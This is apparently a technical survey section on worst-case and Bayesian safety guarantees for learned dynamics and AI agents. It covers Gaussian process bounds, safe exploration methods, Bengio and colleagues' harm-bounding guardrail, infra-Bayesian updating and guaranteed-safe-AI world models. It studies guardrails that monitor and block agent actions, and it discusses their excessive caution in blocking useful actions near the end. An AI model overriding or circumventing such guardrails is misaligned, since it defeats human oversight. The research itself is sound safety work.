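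One correct approach is to draw whole functions from the Gaussian process and follow each through the run, as sampling-based safe reinforcement learning does. Another is to bound the error. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, use the fact that if the model is within $\epsilon$ of the truth at each step, the noise is at most $\bar\eta$, and the dynamics magnify differences between states by at most a factor $L$ per step, then the predicted and true states after $h$ steps differ by at most

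$$(\epsilon+\bar\eta)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

If $\epsilon+\bar\eta=0.01$, the bound after 20 steps is 0.09 for $L=0.9$, 0.57 for $L=1.1$ and about 66 for $L=1.5$.

A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Its average safety probability is the total probability of the weights under which the run stays safe. Calculating this requires an integral over thousands of weights, which has no closed form because the network's output becomes its next input. Exact calculation is NP-hard even for one step. The signs of $n$ random weights can represent the truth values of $n$ variables, and the remaining weights can be fixed so that the network outputs an unsafe state exactly when a given Boolean formula is true. The probability of an unsafe state is then positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

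Simulation still estimates the average to within 0.01, as it does for any belief that can be sampled. To get a bound without sampling error, one can choose a box of weights, compute a range that contains the state at each step for every weight in the box, and check that the range stays in the safe set. If it does, the average safety probability is at least the probability that the belief assigns to the box. Suppose the vehicle is modeled as a network with one weight, $w$, and the edge of the lane is at 2 meters. For every $w$ from 0 to 1.07, the distance after ten steps is at most 1.97 meters. The belief assigns this box a probability of 0.758, which is therefore a certified lower bound, close to the true value of 0.764.

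The bound gets worse as the number of weights increases. If a network has 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each mean holds only about 7% of the belief. Extending the box to four standard deviations raises this to 94%, but makes it harder to show that every network in the box is safe. Adding the probabilities of several boxes that don't overlap can improve the bound, but takes more computation. The method analyses the worst case within each box and uses the belief only to weight the box.

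### The worst case inside a confidence band

Many safety methods built on Gaussian processes also return to the worst case. They use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to form a band around the prediction,

$$\mathcal F=\big\{f:\ |f(x,u)-\mu(x,u)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x,u)\ \text{ for all } x,u\big\},$$

and then require safety for every function in it. A theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie in the band everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\beta$ is large enough and the engineers know a limit $B$ on the function's norm, which measures how rough it is. Data alone can't establish $B$, because a function may have a narrow spike between two measurements.

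The band is an uncertainty set that engineers derive from a belief. It is rectangular because it limits the error at each state separately, and it therefore discards the correlations between states that the Gaussian process used to learn. For the vehicle, a 99% band allows values of $w$ from 0.74 to 1.26 and a distance of nearly 10 meters after ten steps. It also lets the adversary use a different value at each step.

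*Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) turns a learned Gaussian process model into a finite one. The system has unknown deterministic dynamics, observed through noisy measurements. The method divides the safe region into cells and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. The result is an interval MDP, a robust MDP in which each transition probability lies in a known interval. An adversary chooses the probabilities within these intervals, and the method returns bounds on the safety probability from every starting cell, whatever strategy the controller uses.

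To get a lower bound on a transition's probability, they shrink the target cell by a margin and check whether the mean prediction sends the whole starting cell into the shrunken target. If it does, the bound is the probability that the prediction error stays within the margin, which is about 0.96 for two state variables with a probability of 0.98 each. Otherwise the bound is 0, so large cells produce very weak guarantees. Smaller cells help, but their number grows with dimension, as it does on any grid.

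Since the dynamics are deterministic, the 4% represents uncertainty about $f$, but the interval MDP treats it as a new chance of failure at each step. After 20 steps, the guarantee falls to $0.96^{20}\approx0.44$. But if the error is within the margin at all states simultaneously with probability 0.96, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.96.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, return to worst-case analysis using the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. They train an ensemble of neural networks on the same data, use the average prediction as the model, and let the disturbance be any error up to a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The resulting controller is safe if the true error stays within these limits. But the limits are heuristic, because networks trained on the same data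 can make similar predictions that are all wrong. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot.

A worst case can also range over probability distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that lets a fast controller drive for as long as a backup controller could still take over safely. The filter simulates runs with disturbances from an estimated distribution, but the true disturbances may differ from the simulated ones by up to $\beta$. If a change of that size can alter a run's safety margin by at most $L\beta$, counting every simulated run with a margin of $L\beta$ or less as a failure is enough to account for the difference. For a simulated racing car, $L=2$ and $\beta=0.25$, so a run counts as safe only if the car stays more than half a meter from the edge of the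 track. The table shows the share of simulated runs that were safe.

| System | Comparison | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple vehicle among obstacles | 16% (earlier version of the filter) | 96% |
| Racing car with measured errors | 76% (no filter) | 92% |
| F-16 in a canyon | 40% (no filter) | 88% |

The formal guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the risks add up over a run. When Cherenson and colleagues allowed the simple vehicle a failure probability of 0.5 per decision, only 12% of its runs were safe. The guarantee also assumes a verified backup controller, which the racing car and the F-16 did not have.

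### Exploring with a pessimistic model

The exploration methods of 2025 and 2026 require safety in the worst case and favor uncertain states. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) has an agent learn in episodes, with a limit on the expected total cost of each one. The agent starts with a set of policies already known to be safe. In each episode it considers only policies that meet the limit under every plausible model, and picks the one expected to visit the most uncertain states. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, so more policies qualify in the next episode. If the true dynamics satisfy the norm limit, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent meets the cost limit in every episode.

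The agent using Gaussian processes incurred no cost during ten episodes on each of two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that planned with only the mean model was unsafe during learning but ended with higher rewards.

For the next tests, which used camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement. After that, it violated the constraints much less than the comparison methods did, but some violations remained. The theorem doesn't cover this version, and a real robot would need some other way to stay safe during the initial data collection.

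ActSafe also needs to reset the system after each episode. The method of Prajapat and colleagues avoids resets by requiring returnability, which means that each plan must obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model in the band. The agent picks a plan that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the real system follows that plan closely, the agent gets the intended measurement. If the system strays further than small model errors could explain, the model uncertainty must have been large somewhere along the actual route, and the agent has collected data there.

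They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never violates a constraint and exploration ends after a finite time. The proof assumes bounded noise, the norm limit, and an initial safe set within which the agent can steer to any state. It covers only safe policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of other safe policies.

Checking every function in the band would be too slow, so the program approximates the range of possible trajectories with sampled functions. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a drone with six state variables and a car with four. The program's regret, measured by how far it strayed from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics, was about a tenth as high as with two simpler methods. This main comparison does not count constraint violations. For the car, planning a sequence of controls took about 32 milliseconds.

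Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduced SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It starts from a cautious policy that is safe under all the initially plausible models. The agent tries a new policy and tracks the discounted cost so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the safety budget, it switches to the cautious policy at once.

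Wendl and colleagues call the exact worst-case cost over the band intractable. Because the band is rectangular, the obstacle here is the size of the continuous state space, not shared uncertainty. They replace the worst case with an upper bound calculated from the mean dynamics, adding to the cost at each step a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty. Moldovan and Abbeel's bound on the probability of getting home works in the same way. The safety theorem uses

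$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of one step, $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the penalty factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.0001 then adds 0.59 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. With a penalty this large, the agent would use the cautious policy almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate.

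Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with an ensemble of neural networks on five simulated tasks. They gave it cautious policies trained on deliberately inaccurate models of the tasks, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five. On each task, it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limit.

They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, the car's average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and its final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. The limit applies to the expected cost of a run, so the car can still hit a tire occasionally under a policy that meets it.

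## Worst case over the theories the evidence still supports

Engineers protecting a car or a drone can list its state variables and say roughly how they evolve. They can't do this for an AI agent that answers arbitrary questions or acts on the open internet, because almost everything about its environment is uncertain. Some proposals for such agents start from a belief about the whole environment, then guard against the worst case among the possibilities that the evidence still supports.

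### A bound on harm under the true theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail, a program that estimates the risk of each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They call each candidate explanation of the data a theory. A theory $\tau$ assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and it does not need Markov states. The list of theories may be infinite, as long as one can number them. Each has a prior weight $P(\tau)$, and after data $D$ its posterior is

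$$P(\tau\mid D)=\frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)} .$$

Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory $\tau$ gives a probability $h_\tau(x)$ that action $x$ causes it. The guardrail should use the probability under the true theory $\tau^*$, but nobody knows which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the majority can overrule that member. The committee's highest estimate of risk is always at least as high as the right member's, but a large committee will include some members whose estimates are absurdly high. The guardrail therefore has to exclude theories that the evidence has discredited while keeping the true one.

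To see why this is possible, let $p_t$ be the posterior of the true theory after $t$ observations. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $p_t$ by $P_*(z)/\bar P(z)$, where $P_*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the true theory and $\bar P(z)$ is its average probability under the posterior. The expected value of $1/p_{t+1}$ is therefore

$$\frac1{p_t}\sum_{z:\,P_*(z)>0}P_*(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P_*(z)}\;\le\;\frac1{p_t}.$$

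So $1/p_t$ behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. Likewise, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls to $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $K_t$ be the set of theories it keeps. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then

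$$\Pr\Big[h_{\tau^*}(x)\le\max_{\tau\in K_t}h_\tau(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } t\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

A single $\delta$ covers a run of any length, and the data may depend on the agent's own actions. But the bound applies to each action separately, so the risks still add up over the run.

The condition on $\alpha$ depends on the true theory's prior weight, which is unknown. Engineers can only choose $\alpha$ and $\delta$, and the guarantee then holds if the true theory's prior weight is above $\alpha/\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, covering every theory with a prior weight of at least 0.001 requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005.

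If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability gives a valid upper bound on the true probability of harm. They do not say when that point comes. If an agent's actions change its data, the observations are no longer independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the result does not apply.

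### An example with three theories

Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about the risk of an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The average probability of harm is 0.0077, and the full worst case is 0.5. With a cutoff $\alpha$ between 0.01 and about 0.09, the guardrail drops theory C and reports 0.02. If engineers allow a risk of up to 0.05 per action, the guardrail lets the action through with a cutoff in that range but blocks it with a cutoff of 0.01 or less.

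If C is true, the action causes harm half of the time, and the reported bound is too low by a factor of 25. The probability of such a mistake depends on C's prior weight. If C started at 1/3, its posterior had at most a 3% chance of ever falling to 0.01 while C was true. But if C started at 0.01, the data have not lowered its posterior. This can happen when C agrees with A about everything except an action that nobody has tried. A cutoff of 0.02 would then exclude C from the start, and no amount of ordinary data would raise its posterior above the cutoff.

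A worst case over a limited set of theories can be less cautious than an average over all of them. If B's probability of harm were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the average would be 0.0061, but the worst case without C would be 0.002.

Unlike a percentile criterion, the cutoff also doesn't limit the total share of the belief that a guarantee leaves out. If one theory has a posterior of 0.5 and a hundred others have 0.005 each, a cutoff of 0.01 drops all hundred, which together account for half of the belief.

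### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. There are ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones marks which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of marked features it has. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible lists are the theories, and they start with equal weights.

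If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average equals the threshold sets off an explosion half of the time. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting, each lasting at most 25 steps.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guardrail that knew the true theory nearly eliminated deaths when the permitted risk per action was small enough. At a permitted risk of 0.1, deaths were common even then, since 25 actions that each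 carry that risk have a 93% chance of killing the agent.

The theorem gives no guarantee in this experiment unless $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, and 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were still at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer actions. For actions that were harmful half of the time, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

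### Later versions of the proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases a larger proposal, called Scientist AI, on a Bayesian posterior over theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal for a system that estimates the probabilities of statements about the world. The guardrail now uses the predictor's own estimate of the posterior probability of harm instead of searching for the most cautious theory. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

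In the three-theory example, this guardrail would use the average of 0.0077, even if C were true. The paper states that its safety claim is relative to the posterior, and it treats whether the posterior reflects a danger as a separate question. Its main theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The probability of this is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

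The paper illustrates how small the share might be with a harm that requires 10,000 separate errors, each present in 1% of predictors. If the errors were independent, the share would be $10^{-20000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, and a common cause of the errors could make the share far larger, as with redundant safety checks that all miss the same faults.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also average over theories, but make the agent cautious by changing the payoffs. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If $L=1{,}000$ and harm would mean receiving $-L$ forever, a 0.2% probability of harm is enough to trigger the handover, so the three-theory average of 0.77% would too. They prove that the agent's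 own optimizing policy never causes an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it before. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's theories.

### Infra-Bayesian decisions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, lets an agent be uncertain about some things without assigning them probabilities. It represents this uncertainty with a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set, which is a max-min problem.

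The new part is how the agent updates on evidence. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and taking the worst case again, can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. This happens to the robot that is equally likely to start on either bank of the river. Its best plan includes using the southern bridge (success probability $0.9+w$), because the wind's effect there cancels out its effect on the northern bridge ($1-w$). But once the robot finds itself on the south bank and recalculates the worst case, it prefers the ferry (0.94).

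Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by attaching an offset to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale factor and $b$ is the offset. The pair gives a reward function $f$ the value

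$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b .$$

When an observation rules out some histories, the update removes them from $\mu$ and adds the reward they would have contributed to $b$. For the robot on the south bank, the remaining distribution has a weight of 1/2, and the offset for wind $w$ is $\tfrac12(1-w)$, the contribution of the north bank. The two choices now have the worst-case values

$$\text{bridge: }\min_w\big[\tfrac12(0.9+w)+\tfrac12(1-w)\big]=0.95,\qquad
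\text{ferry: }\min_w\big[\tfrac12(0.94)+\tfrac12(1-w)\big]=0.92 .$$

The robot keeps to its plan. A final rescaling makes a constant reward of 0 worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 worth 1, without changing which choice is best. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also average over unknowns for which it has prior probabilities, and take the worst case over others.

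### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with classical reinforcement learning. When they gave the agent a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems.

In another test, one arm's success probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4. This choice loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while always choosing the first arm can lose up to 0.5. But the classical agents that did worse had priors concentrated on one pair of extreme values. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

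They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills one of two boxes based on its prediction of the agent's choice. The agent picked the best strategy at every level of predictor accuracy. It received the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test required no learning.

The most informative test used two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was which but took the worst case over whether the world was risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

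| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. When almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent, because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. The experiment therefore supports worst-case planning when a prior might be far too optimistic, but also shows that such planning can increase regret when the prior is accurate.

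All of these problems have finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and the agent considers only a few hypotheses. To keep the computation manageable, the program stores only the corner points of each set, since at least one of them is always a worst case. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. The program then evaluates every policy on a fixed list against every stored point. Aryal and colleagues report no running times, and they leave problems with several steps, large hypothesis classes and continuous states to future work.

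### Levels of world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework that has room for both approaches. A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how reliably the system meets the specification according to the model. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

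| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models made by people |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
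| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place a learned Bayesian posterior over theories at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks. The harm bound requires the true theory to have enough prior weight. Engineers can't measure that weight, but they can run the level 2 test, which checks whether the system gives reasonable weight to established scientific models.

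Level 5 is the worst case over all possible worlds. Almost any action does harm in at least one of them, so this level suits only requirements on the system's outputs themselves, such as a maximum voltage.

Credal sets express uncertainty within a world model, so infra-Bayesianism does not belong to a single level. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle uncertainty both with and without probabilities. For human behavior, which is hard to model both accurately and understandably, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check all of them.

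### If the true theory is missing

The harm bound fails if the true theory is not on the list, because its prior weight is 0 and no positive cutoff is small enough. The posterior may also never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 90% or 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 90% theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, which gives one of the two wrong theories odds of about 43 million to one. The favored theory keeps changing as the tosses continue.

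With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the observations best, if some theories are strictly better than the rest. But a theory can predict everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

A longer list is less likely to omit the truth, but it spreads the prior more thinly. A common choice is to include every theory that a computer program can express and halve the weight for each extra bit of program length. A theory with a 1,000-bit program then has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, and the cutoff has to be even smaller.

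Infra-Bayesianism needs a weaker assumption, that at least one useful partial description of the environment is true. Its hypotheses can be partial descriptions, such as "the wind stays below 0.1", that leave everything else unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) explains that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, about as much as the best guarantee from any hypothesis that is true of its environment. Bengio and colleagues also list bounds based on partial theories as an open problem.

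Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such an AI might rely on a model that people can't inspect, or one that is accurate only about what its plans require.

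### The search for the worst theory

The exploding bandit has ten features and therefore 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to check them all. With 100 features, there would be about $10^{30}$, too many to check. The search is NP-hard in general, like the other worst-case searches over many shared unknowns.

Bengio and colleagues say that finding the set of theories above the cutoff is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to propose cautious theories, or sampling in a way that favors them. An approximate search may miss the worst theory, so the guarantee holds only if one can bound the search's error.

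Infra-Bayesian planning has a similar limit. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study bandits in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm and an adversary chooses from that set. They give a polynomial-time learner for when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the constraints are linear. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, the best possible rate. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which this planning is easy but learning is still hard.

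### Bounds that block useful actions

A small cutoff helps keep the true theory under consideration, but it also keeps pessimistic theories that fit the data. One such theory might be that everything works as usual until the agent opens a certain file, which causes a disaster. Nothing observed before then counts against this theory. If its posterior stays above the cutoff, the guardrail, like a robust shield, blocks the action that would provide evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues call this excessive caution an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior.

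Ebtekar and Cohen's agent learns from mentors in this way. They prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while random handovers to mentors become ever rarer. But the handovers also become longer. With their published schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, these handovers alone would leave mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers all computable environments.
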